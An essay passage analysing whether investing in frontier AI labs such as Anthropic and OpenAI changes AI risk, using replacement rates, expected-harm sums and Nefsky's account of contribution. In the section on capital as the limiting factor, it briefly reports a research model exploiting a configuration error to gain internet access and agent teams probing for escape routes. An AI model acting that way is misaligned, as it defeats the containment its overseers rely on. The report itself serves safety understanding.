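Even without a lead investor, the outcome might have been much the same, because a rival lab could have filled the gap. Anthropic's founders might have joined Google, or another start-up might have hired them and pursued the same research. Suppose there was a 10% chance that no replacement lead would appear and, if none did, a 50% chance that no rival would fill the gap. Let D* be the round effect in the case where no rival fills it, and assume that a rival who does fill it removes the effect completely. Then

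E = 0.1 × 0.5 × D* = 0.05D*

So a twentieth of the effect, or 0.05D*, remains after two layers of replacement. D as defined earlier already accounts for what rivals would do, so in this example D is half of D*, and the same result is 0.1D. Multiplying D by the 50% again would count the rivals twice.

The 50% must be the chance that no rival fills the gap given that no other lead investor has appeared. These two failures are likely to go together. If investors in 2021 cared too little about AI to fund the people behind GPT-3, they would probably not have funded a second team to do the same work. OpenAI and Google could still have filled the gap, but the chance that nobody did might then be 80%, which raises the expected difference to 0.08D*. The two layers therefore protect the investor less than they would if they were independent.

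### When the round happens anyway

These sums treat any substitute as identical to Tallinn. To allow for differences, let q be the chance that nobody steps in, and let T be the change in expected harm from having this investor instead of the substitute. Then

E = q × D + (1 − q) × T

If q is 5%, T counts 19 times as heavily as D. So if having Tallinn instead of a venture fund changed the risk by more than D/19, it mattered more than the chance that the round would have failed.

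Delay is the simplest example. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, and Anthropic announced the round about five months after the founders left. Finding a lead investor among dozens of sceptical funds could have taken longer. Suppose that losing the round would have delayed dangerous AI by twelve months and a slower round would have delayed it by one (both figures are invented). If the harm is proportional to the time lost, T is a twelfth of D, and the second part of the formula is about 0.08D. Adding the 0.05D from the chance of no round gives an expected difference of about 0.13D, more than half of which comes from the one-month delay.

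Terms could also work in the opposite direction. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. A fund that wanted a quick return might have pressed for an early release. If so, T was negative, and Tallinn's money did some good just by taking the fund's place. His remark about valuation fits this reading. If venture funds would have paid a higher price, the founders gave up more of the company than they had to in order to get Tallinn and his fellow investors. They would do that only for something they valued more than the difference in price and could not get from a substitute, such as freedom from commercial pressure.

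But a sympathetic investor may have little influence after investing. Tallinn did not take a board seat, though he argued for giving one to an AI safety researcher he trusted. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic replied that its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn concluded that his plan to steer AI companies by investing in them had failed.

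The effect of an investor's endorsement is harder to measure. In a separate discussion of Dai's refusal to invest, one participant told him that his sum would have been trivial and that he could have invested while saying publicly that he did not endorse the company. Another replied that most of Anthropic's early talent went there because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it. He added that companies tend to shut critical investors out of later rounds, and that anyone with a large stake in a lab loses money by supporting regulation that would hurt it. If he is right about the recruits, early investors known for their concern about safety gave Anthropic an endorsement that no venture fund could have matched. Tallinn thought it plausible that these investors' names had helped with recruiting, but was not sure. Tallinn's critic suggested that investors with doubts should publish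 them before investing, so that engineers could weigh them before applying. This would reduce the unintended endorsement, if the company still accepted the money.

### If everyone had refused

Tallinn's critic thought that people worried about AI should have agreed not to help another company of this kind get started, so his case did not depend on one investor's refusal. Under such an agreement, Anthropic would have lost advisers and recruits as well as investors. The critic admitted that this would have alienated the founders and that the community would have lost its influence over their work.

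A joint refusal can matter even if a single one does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that Tallinn's refusal alone had a 5% chance of stopping the round, and a refusal by the whole circle had a 20% chance. If there was a 30% chance that the others would follow him, his refusal had a (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 5%) = 9.5% chance of stopping it. In this example, the lead investor's influence over others nearly doubles the chance, which would have stayed at 5% for an investor nobody would have followed.

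Tallinn conceded that the criticism is fair if one asks which policy would be best for everyone who reasons as he does. He had in mind functional decision theory, which says a person should choose as if she were choosing for every decision process like her own. On that theory, a refusal by Tallinn might count as a refusal by all similar investors, without his having to influence them. Dai, whose decision Tallinn had cited, rejected this argument for the criticism. He thinks people differ so much in their attitudes to risk, their ethics and their opinions of AI that hardly anyone's choice is tied to anyone else's in this way. If so, a joint refusal needs ordinary persuasion, and its value to each person depends on the chance that the persuasion works.

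### Half a billion from FTX

The claim that another investor would have stepped in is harder to defend for Anthropic's next round, in 2022. That round raised $580 million, nearly five times as much as the first. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor, and FTX reportedly put in $500 million, or 86% of the total. Two other participants, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were close colleagues of Bankman-Fried. The remaining named investors had all taken part in the first round, and none was a venture fund.

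The price also suggests that a substitute would have been hard to find. Big Technology gives FTX's stake as 13.56%, which implies a company worth about $3.7 billion if that was the stake just after the purchase. The first large venture investment came a year later, from Spark Capital. Clark reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Spark was leading a $300 million investment. Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023) shows that the round had grown to $450 million by May 2023, with Google and Salesforce among the participants. Forbes puts the valuation at $5 billion. So even after ChatGPT had made AI famous, venture investors supplied less money than FTX had, at a valuation about 10% to 35% higher. Forbes adds that most traditional funds still stayed away because they feared spending billions on an unsuccessful competitor.

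Anthropic does, however, seem to have had some bargaining power. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried was enthusiastic about AI and interested in safety, but that Amodei had seen enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. A company with no alternative might not have insisted on these terms, although Bankman-Fried may not have minded them. Much more money also came later. By October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, Google had invested $300 million and Amazon $4 billion, while FTX had collapsed and its cheated customers were hoping to recover some of their losses from its stake in Anthropic.

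That money came too late to simply replace FTX's. Without FTX, Anthropic would have had a much smaller computing budget for part of 2022 and 2023, and it might have had less to show Google and Amazon. A fair guess might be a 40% chance that nobody else would have supplied a similar sum within a year, compared with 5% or 20% for the first round. Each figure applies to its own round's D, and the two values of D may differ, because refusing the first investment might have prevented the lab from starting, while refusing the second would have left a working lab with a smaller budget.

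### If the lab makes AI safer

The sign of D determines whether any of these amounts counts against the investor. Tallinn says that he and his advisers regularly debate their uncertainty about the sign when they decide on grants. When he tries to imagine a world where he had declined to invest in Anthropic, he does not find it obviously better.

Amodei argues that D is negative because Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which a lab that builds leading models with good safety practices puts pressure on its competitors to adopt them. Anthropic needs large sums for this, because competitors are unlikely to copy a lab that has fallen behind. The argument can hold even if Anthropic's own models are dangerous, so long as its example reduces the danger from other labs by more. In 2023 Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading labs. He praised its decision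 to hold Claude back and its method of making models follow written principles. If the founders had instead stayed at a lab whose leaders they did not trust, they would have advanced its models with less influence over how it used them.

The opposing argument is that a lab can lead only by building the systems it considers dangerous, and that each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic held Claude back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a rush anyway. Anthropic then needed far more money to train a model that could compete with ChatGPT. By 2023 Tallinn was no longer sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing this work, however careful they were. Even if Anthropic's safety practices are as good as its supporters say, its entry may still have made the world more dangerous.

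The disagreement is about how much other labs copied and how much they sped up because of Anthropic. Both effects are real possibilities, and nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without the company. An investor can still put rough numbers on her uncertainty. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that the round adds 4 units of expected harm and a 40% chance that it removes 5:

D = (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 5) = +0.4

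If she changes the chances to 50% each, D becomes −0.5 and the round goes from harmful to beneficial. Reasonable people could easily disagree by those ten percentage points. With a 5% chance of being pivotal and an otherwise identical substitute, her expected difference changes from +0.02 to −0.025, so her investment now counts in her favour.

If another investor would have stepped in, an investor deserves less credit for Anthropic's effects as well as less blame, and by the same proportion. An investor who says that Anthropic made AI safer cannot claim the whole improvement and also say that venture funds would certainly have invested instead. Tallinn is consistent if he claims only the benefit of displacing a worse investor, which belongs to T. By the same rule, if D is negative, the people who refused to invest gave up only a small chance of making the world safer, so Dai has little reason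 to blame himself.

The relevant D is also the one for cases in which no other investor would have stepped in, and it may differ from the average. In those cases investors had little interest in AI, so the race was probably slower and a new competitor had more room to speed it up. There is also less need for a careful lab at the front of a slow race. An investor who thinks Anthropic was good for the world because the race was already unstoppable is relying on the cases in which someone else was most likely to have supplied the money.

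To justify investing, Dai would want the overall effect to be clearly positive, not just positive in expectation. He has said that he does not regret missing a gain of about 350 times his money, partly because well-meaning people so often make things worse. Requiring such a margin can make sense as a correction for bias, though expected harm alone gives no reason for it, since a small expected benefit is still a benefit. The people invited to invest in 2021 mostly knew and admired the founders, and they stood to become very rich if they judged the company safe enough to fund. In the example above, an investor who puts the chance of harm at 50% and suspects that friendship and money have lowered her estimate by ten points should decline.

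## OpenAI's round of autumn 2026: when investors held back

The evidence on Anthropic's early rounds is mostly people's recollections, but the press covered OpenAI's round of autumn 2026 almost weekly. Investors offered OpenAI less money than it asked for, which is rare for a leading lab. The coverage relies on anonymous sources, and the round was still open in early December, but the episode gives some idea of what a lab does when money it hoped for does not come.

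### From $30 billion to $11 billion

In March 2026 OpenAI raised a record $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. According to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could raise $10Bn in fresh funding* (2026), Amazon promised $50 billion of this, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. OpenAI hoped to list its shares later that year, but in September it postponed the listing to 2027 and set out to raise another $30 billion privately. Most reports say it wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, while Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* puts the figure at $1.5 trillion.

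*OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (The Business Times, October 2026) reported that OpenAI presented a $1.4 trillion valuation as fixed before it had a lead investor to negotiate with. Funds from the United Arab Emirates were then discussing an investment of up to $10 billion. Morgan Stanley offered the shares to its wealthy clients and found them much less eager than in earlier rounds. By 23 October, OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to the Greek site ot.gr, citing the Financial Times. It still wanted to raise $30 billion and gave investors until 30 October to commit.

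OpenAI then also cut the round's target size to $20 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026), which mentioned a later offer to wealthy individuals that might help to reach it. On 6 November OpenAI completed a first close of about $11 billion. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* names the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price among the investors, and one of its sources expected the rest "in the coming weeks". But on 1 December the Financial Times reported, citing six people, that OpenAI was struggling to fill the round and had extended the deadline. Reports the next day still put the money secured at $11 billion.

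Investors reportedly held back because of the price, OpenAI's losses and the state of the market. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic. *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026) reported that some investors therefore saw no reason to value the two companies so similarly. Technology shares had fallen because of worries about the cost of data centres. Some investors had already put large sums into OpenAI, and others wanted to see the price of Anthropic's public offering before committing.

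None of these accounts mentions an investor who stayed out for fear of a catastrophe. The round is therefore evidence about what happens when investors hold back, whatever their reason, and a refusal on principle might have different effects.

Several news organisations reported the cuts to the price and the size from their own sources, so those cuts are well supported. The December account comes from one newspaper, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to UA.News' *FT*. Investors who are still bargaining also gain from talk of weak demand. OpenAI answered that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out that the difficulty was in completing the round, not in raising any money at all.

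### Estimating a replacement rate

If other investors had fully replaced the money that some withheld, OpenAI would not have needed to cut its target. The replacement rate within the round was therefore below 100%, at least at the price OpenAI was asking. We can't tell how far below without knowing how much investors withheld.

Suppose that OpenAI expected its $30 billion from particular investors, who then withheld a sum W between them, and that newcomers made up a sum F. The round falls short by W − F, and the replacement rate is

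r = F / W = 1 − (shortfall / W)

If OpenAI eventually gets $20 billion, the shortfall is $10 billion. W cannot be more than the $30 billion expected, so r is at most 1 − 10/30, or 67%. If OpenAI never gets more than the $11 billion, the limit is 37%. (These limits are illustrative and not from a published source.) r would reach either limit only if every expected investor had dropped out and newcomers had supplied all the money. SoftBank, Coatue and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were in talks in October and took part in November, so W was smaller than $30 billion and r was probably well below the limit.

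This method has two weaknesses. First, the $30 billion was a hoped-for total rather than a sum of commitments, and if investors never meant to put in more than $20 billion, nobody withheld the other $10 billion. Second, investors held back at the same time and for the same reasons, so those who might have replaced one another were all hesitating, whereas a single investor who refuses in a calm market is easier to replace.

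Someone deciding in late November could learn more from the unfilled part of the round than from any average. OpenAI still had room for about $9 billion, so anyone willing to pay its price could already invest. One more refusal would not have let anybody in, as it would have in an oversubscribed round. Other investors would have replaced the money only if the round later filled up anyway, or if OpenAI responded to the gap by pressing them harder.

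OpenAI was already pressing its existing investors for money. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a financial adviser who said there had been "lots of arm twisting" of these investors and that not one wealthy client had shown interest. A lab that has already pressed its investors this way will find it hard to replace another billion by pressing them again.

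OpenAI could, however, have lowered the price again. If $1.25 trillion is the value before the new money, a $20 billion sale gives the buyers 1.6% of the company. At March's valuation of $852 billion, they would get 2.3%. The existing owners would have given up another 0.7% of the company, which seems a small amount to give up to fill the round. OpenAI accepted less money instead. Perhaps it did not urgently need the last few billion, or perhaps it feared that a lower price now would mean a lower price at the listing. Part of the shortfall was therefore its own choice, so an investor who refused to invest at $1.25 trillion cannot be sure that nobody would have taken her place at $1 trillion.

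### Money from outside the round

OpenAI's budget need not shrink by as much as the funding round did, because the company plans to borrow. However, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* notes that OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get. A loan is also an imperfect substitute for investment, because the lab must pay it back. At 10% interest, for example, each $1 billion borrowed would leave $100 million a year less for everything else.

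OpenAI told investors that it expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. This increase is seven times the cut in the round's target, but most of that revenue would not replace an investor's money, because OpenAI expects it whether or not a given investor pays. The replacement rate should include only income that OpenAI would seek because of the gap. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* says that OpenAI had cut prices on its cheaper models and might cut them further. If a shortage of cash led it to decide against further price cuts, any extra income would count.

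The same test applies to the listing, which Sky News Arabia places in the first half of 2027. OpenAI will sell shares then anyway, so only the extra shares it sells to cover the gap count as replacement funding. That money would arrive some months late, and investors told the Financial Times that the listing might value OpenAI at less than $1.25 trillion.

A lab can also lease computing capacity and pay for it over time, in which case the owner of the data centre bears the initial cost. The autumn deal gave OpenAI first claim on new capacity that its partners were building in the UAE. The Emirati investors are therefore harder to replace than the amount they invested suggests, because an American pension fund could have supplied the same money but probably not the data centres.

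Finally, money that an investor withholds from OpenAI may go to another lab. OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking money from largely the same investors that autumn. If an investor buys a billion dollars of Anthropic's shares instead, OpenAI has less to spend and Anthropic may have more. The effect on total risk then depends on how much risk each lab's spending adds.

### The SoftBank condition

SoftBank's March 2025 contract with OpenAI made the size of its investment depend on whether OpenAI reorganised its for-profit subsidiary. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the company agreed to invest up to $40 billion and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI reorganised by the end of the year (or, in some circumstances, early 2026),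 and $10 billion if it did not.

Fortune (2025), relaying Bloomberg, reported that this could reduce SoftBank's own total investment from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that OpenAI could then look for other investors to make up the difference. So the parties foresaw that others might replace the money, but nobody guaranteed it.

The $10 billion therefore depended on one legal event, the reorganisation. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record* (2025), it needed approval from Microsoft and California's attorney general. Even without contributing any money, either of them could have been pivotal for a larger sum than almost any investor in the round.

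OpenAI met the condition in October 2025, and SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. Nobody can observe whether other investors would have supplied that money if SoftBank had not, but SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) describes the co-investors' part as "oversubscribed and upsized". That part came to $11 billion instead of $10 billion, so at least one extra billion was available at the end of 2025, and perhaps much more. Less than a year later, OpenAI could not fill a round half the size, though at more than four times the valuation. The replacement rate in one round is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the next, even for the same company.

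The condition also pressured OpenAI to become a more conventional business. If that made OpenAI more or less careful, the effect belongs to T, the difference between having this investor and having a substitute, because a substitute might have invested the same sum without the condition.

Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money also depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Postponing the listing therefore postponed this payment too, unless OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence first. The payment is larger than the entire sum OpenAI sought in the autumn.

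### From cheque to risk

The first step is how an investor's cheque affects the size of the round. The example of the $2 billion investor assumed that the lab had to raise $10 billion or abandon the round. OpenAI's round had no such minimum, or at least none above $11 billion, because OpenAI took that sum and kept looking for more. Each missing dollar that nobody replaced therefore made the round a dollar smaller.

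The next link, from money to computing power, does have steps, because companies build data-centre capacity in large blocks. Computing is by far OpenAI's largest cost, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. The company's needs grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and it has signed letters of intent for another 30 gigawatts at about $1.4 trillion. That works out at $47 billion per gigawatt, so $1 billion pays for roughly 21 megawatts, or about 1% of what OpenAI used in 2025. Losing $1 billion might therefore change nothing, or it might make OpenAI put off an order much larger than 21 megawatts.

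An investor who has no idea how close OpenAI is to its next order is like Kagan's customer at the butcher's, so the size of the orders does not affect how much computing power her money adds on average. But OpenAI's finance department knows more than she does, and if it keeps enough cash in reserve that no order depends on the last billion, she is more like the T-shirt buyer.

OpenAI needs computing power to serve 1.2 billion weekly users as well as to train models, so more computing power does not automatically mean more training. The company also has projects in robotics and chip design. A lab that runs short will presumably first cut what it values least, which is unlikely to be its largest training run. An investor who multiplies her share of the budget by the danger of the most advanced model therefore probably overstates her effect. However, cuts to services can reduce later revenue,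 and with it later training.

The last step in the argument is from training to risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level for models that could open up unprecedented ones. Each level requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI drew these lines for its own decisions, and they may not be thresholds in the sense used here, because the underlying risk may increase gradually. A model just above a line need not be much more dangerous than one just below it, and may even be safer if the company guards it better.

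OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. The first close of the round came three months later, so the autumn investors did not pay for that step. Their money can affect later models and how widely OpenAI runs its existing ones.

### Whether capital was the limiting factor

While OpenAI was looking for money, it halted some of its training for safety reasons. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems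 and repaired the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

Another billion dollars could not have restarted the most advanced training during those 11 days, because engineers first had to find and fix the flaws. The round could still have affected risk. The August and September pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year. Even if OpenAI lost all the training it would have done on those days, and the effect of money is proportional to training time, D for a year's funding falls by only 7%. The September pause had also ended five weeks before the first investors paid.

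Over a longer period the evidence is mixed. The Information estimated that OpenAI would burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to the site that carried Faisal's article. At that rate the first close covers about three months. But money from the March round was still coming in. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) schedules its $30 billion from that round in three equal payments, the last on 1 October. If SoftBank kept to the schedule, it paid OpenAI almost as much on that day as all the investors in the first close did in November. (SoftBank borrowed the full $10 billion for its July payment, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), so that money came indirectly from banks.) Opposition to new data centres may also limit how fast any lab can turn cash into computing power.

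Safety work also takes money. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security standards brought significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Extra funds can pay for this work, which lowers risk if OpenAI would otherwise have skipped it. If OpenAI would have insisted on it anyway, the extra money mainly lets training resume sooner.

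An investor might go further and claim that the autumn round made D negative, because a lab with cash in hand can afford to pause. OpenAI did cite its safety work when it postponed the listing, and private money made the postponement easier. But OpenAI began both pauses before it received any of the new money, so it evidently did not need this round to stop. The claim would have to be about later pauses, which a lab short of cash might be tempted to end early.

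### A cheque for $1 billion

Suppose that an investor is considering $1 billion in late November and believes that the round would otherwise end at $19 billion or less unless someone takes her place. She puts the chance that others would fill her place at 30%, and at first ignores money from outside the round. Her replacement rate is then 30%. If she also expects loans, extra share sales and leases to make up five-sevenths of whatever gap remains, the rate rises to 80%:

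r = 0.3 + (0.7 × 5/7) = 0.8

At 100%, the replaceability claim is true as far as money goes.

To turn these rates into expected differences, let m be the expected harm that OpenAI adds with each extra billion it has to spend. Then, in billions of dollars,

E = (1 − r) × 1 × m

The calculation assumes that OpenAI could find $4 billion elsewhere if the whole $20 billion round failed. The round therefore adds only $16 billion to its budget, and m is D/16 if each billion does equal harm. Setting m at D/20 would count some of the replacement twice, because D already allows for what OpenAI would do if the whole round failed. The table also uses the figures above for the cost of computing power and for OpenAI's cash use. All the replacement rates, and the $4 billion, are assumptions for illustration, and the calculation is not from a published source.

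| Replacement rate | Money OpenAI lacks if she stays out | Equivalent computing power | Equivalent cash use | Expected difference | Pro-rata share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | none | none | 0 | 5% of D |
| 80% | $200 million | 4 megawatts | 1.6 days | 1.3% of D | 5% of D |
| 30% | $700 million | 15 megawatts | 5.7 days | 4.4% of D | 5% of D |

Nothing in the reports supports the first row. OpenAI was struggling to find buyers for billions of dollars' worth of shares, and if one investor's refusal made others hesitate, the rate could be lower than she thinks. The 30% row fits conditions inside the round. For the lab's finances as a whole, 80% is a reasonable guess, but the rate depends on how long one waits. The same cheque could have a replacement rate of 30% at the end of 2026 and 80% a year later, after OpenAI has borrowed and listed its shares. If the danger comes from what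 OpenAI trains that winter, the 30% rate applies.

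## Anthropic's Series H in May 2026: when more money is offered than was asked for

Investors offered Anthropic far more money than it had asked for, six months before OpenAI was struggling to fill its autumn round. If the replaceability claim is true of any round, it should be true of Anthropic's Series H. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in that round, at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. Its initial target was $30 billion, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

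The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources said each put in more than $2 billion. Anthropic named six more firms as co-leads and another 18 as significant investors. The chipmakers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also invested undisclosed sums, which helped push the round past its target. Another $15 billion came from large cloud companies that had promised it earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon.

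Because of those earlier promises, "more than double" may overstate the demand. New commitments came to $50 billion, two-thirds more than the target if the target covered only new money. The target was also a minimum. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) reported on 12 May that the company wanted "at least" that much.

### If one investor had withdrawn

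Even if Anthropic would have abandoned the round for less than $30 billion in new money, an investor with $2 billion and nine others like her could have withdrawn without stopping the round. All four leads could have withdrawn instead, if none of them had put in more than $5 billion. The $30 billion minimum is a harsh assumption, because a company with so many offers had little reason to set one.

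These sums depend on the other investors staying. A lead investor's withdrawal can frighten them, since they rely partly on its judgement of the price. But this round had four leads, and Anthropic had received several unsolicited proposals before it decided to raise money. The talks were at an early stage on 12 May, and the company announced the result 16 days later. Finding a replacement would probably have taken days, rather than the months it might have taken in 2021. Anthropic could also have survived a failed round, since it had raised $30 billion in February and was on course for its first profitable quarter.

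If the chance that one withdrawal would have stopped the round was 1 in 1,000 (a guess, and probably too high), the expected difference by this route is 0.1% of D. The pro-rata share of an investor who put in $2 billion is about 3% of D, about thirty times as much.

### Fixed and expandable rounds

Even if an oversubscribed round would have gone ahead without an investor's money, her money could still have made the round larger. Whether it did depends on what the company does with the surplus, so she can't conclude from oversubscription alone that her money made no difference.

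In a fixed round the company sells a set amount of shares and turns away the rest of the offers, so each cheque it accepts displaces another. In an expandable round it accepts every offer, so each cheque adds money. A company can also enlarge a round up to some limit and then start turning investors away. Suppose that one investor offers $2 billion and the others offer $78 billion between them (the figures are invented):

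| What the lab does | Raised with her offer | Raised without it | Money her offer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $30 billion and no more | $30 billion | $30 billion | none |
| Accepts every offer | $80 billion | $78 billion | $2 billion |
| Accepts offers up to $65 billion | $65 billion | $65 billion | none |
| Accepts offers up to $79 billion | $79 billion | $78 billion | $1 billion |

When the lab accepts every offer, the replacement rate is zero, no matter how many other people want to invest. In this respect, a very popular round can resemble OpenAI's unfilled one, because both still have room for more money.

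The round's growth from a first target of $30 billion to $65 billion is good evidence that many of the investors added money instead of displacing one another. It is much weaker evidence about the last few billion, because Anthropic may have enlarged the round and then capped it. Silicon Canals reported that existing shareholders had asked for more shares than they could get, which would fit the third row of the table. The report relied on unnamed investors, who gain from talk of strong demand, so it deserves limited weight.

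Even if this is accurate, Anthropic may have limited how much its existing shareholders could invest to make room for new investors it especially wanted, and still enlarged the round to fit them in. In that case, the replacement rate varied by investor. An existing shareholder would have replaced an ordinary fund that withdrew, but the round might have been smaller if a chipmaker had withdrawn.

If an investor thinks there was a 30% chance that the round could still expand when she joined, she should expect her $2 billion to have added $600 million, a replacement rate of 70%. The rate is higher if she counts money Anthropic could have raised later. Orders for its public offering in November came to about six times the shares available, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), so the company could probably have made up the missing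 money then, though about half a year late.

Displacing another investor can also affect other labs' funding. Suppose an investor in Anthropic would otherwise have bought government bonds, and the fund she displaces puts its $2 billion into a rival lab with room for more investors. Her investment then leaves Anthropic's budget unchanged and adds $2 billion to the rival's. If the fund buys bonds instead, no lab gains anything. An investor who says she merely took someone else's place should therefore ask where the displaced money went.

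### What the extra billions changed

Anthropic said it would spend the money on safety research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), computing power and its products. It had an obvious use for more computing power. Babu and Seetharaman (2026), in *Anthropic tops valuation of AI pioneer OpenAI*, reported that the company had struggled to meet demand and had limited customers' use at peak hours.

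But Anthropic may have been short of data centres and chips rather than cash. In the weeks before the announcement, it had signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and Broadcom. OpenAI's plans imply a cost of about $47 billion per gigawatt, so the $35 billion above the original target would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt, or 7% of what Anthropic had just arranged. The extra money cannot have caused those agreements unless Anthropic signed them expecting a large round.

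Cash still matters after a company signs a spending commitment, because large reserves make the commitment safer. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud technologies. One investor adds little to its reserves, however. At its May sales rate of $47 billion a year, Anthropic took in $2 billion from customers about every 16 days.

The chipmakers may be an exception. Anthropic said its relationships with them would help it expand its computing power reliably. If their investment gave Anthropic priority for memory chips, a fund with the same money could not have replaced them.

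An outsider can't tell what Anthropic would have given up if it had raised $63 billion instead of $65 billion. The last $2 billion may have added risk if Anthropic would otherwise have delayed a training run, or reduced risk if it would otherwise have cut safety research. So a replacement rate well below 100% doesn't show that the investor added much harm, or any.

### Helping without making a difference

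The usual excuse depends on the assumption that an act which makes no difference to an outcome does nothing useful towards it. Nefsky, whose view came up earlier, thinks this is a mistake. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that many people don't expect their vote to decide the election but believe they are making small but real progress towards electing their candidate, and she thinks they are right.

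Not every contribution helps, though. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* sets out an exact condition that Nefsky gave in a 2017 paper. Suppose an act of type X could be part of what causes an outcome Y. Nefsky counts the act as non-superfluous, and therefore able to help, exactly when there is still a chance, as the person acts, that Y will not happen and that its failure will be "due, at least in part, to a lack of X-ing". So Y must be possible but not certain, and a shortage of such acts must be part of what might explain its failure. If an act could help bring about a harm, that is a reason not to do it.

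Her example of a parking meter shows why the last part is needed. A driver finds the meter already paid until six, when parking becomes free, and adds money anyway. The police see that the meter is paid past six and don't write a ticket. The driver's coins are part of the cause of her not getting a ticket, but they are superfluous, because she was never going to get one for an unpaid meter. She might still have got one for parking over the line, but more coins would not have prevented that.

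Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, makes explicit the further requirement that it be possible for Y to occur at least partly because enough people did X. She adds that an act that meets the conditions could help, but it does so only if Y occurs and the act is part of the cause.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, restates the idea more loosely. She still holds that people need a reason connected with their possible influence on the outcome, but she deliberately gives no necessary and sufficient conditions for a contribution to be non-superfluous. She calls that an open question and takes no stand on her earlier answer, so the exact test is still the one from 2017.

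Nefsky's test differs from a count of expected harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Anthropic will order another data centre if it raises at least $50 billion. An investor with $2 billion sees a 95% chance that the others will supply at least $50 billion, and a 5% chance that the market will crash and they will supply less than $40 billion. Her money wouldn't change the outcome in either case, so its expected effect on the order is zero. But the order could still fail for lack of investment, so by Nefsky's test her $2 billion could help to bring it about. If the data centre is dangerous, that is a reason not to invest.

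### A round that could not fail

The verdict changes if the others are certain to supply enough. Asker describes people with buckets bailing out a sinking ship that also has infallible pumps, set to start automatically just before it is too late. If the people save the ship first, each bucketful is part of the cause, but it is superfluous because the pumps guaranteed the outcome. Nefsky has a similar example, Certain Water, of what she calls a closed case. People can pour their pints into a cart for thirsty men in the desert, but a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart whatever they do.

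Investors waiting to join an oversubscribed round seem much like the pumps. If it was certain that they would step in, then by Nefsky's test none of the actual investors helped the round go ahead, even though together they supplied the money. A rule that divided responsibility among those who helped would therefore assign it to nobody.

The test does not clear these investors of helping to make the round as large as it was. If Anthropic was still accepting new offers, the round could have ended at $60 billion for lack of investment, and each of them could have helped bring it to $65 billion. But in an expandable round, a cheque makes the total larger than it would otherwise have been, so an investor could not have claimed that the money would have come anyway.

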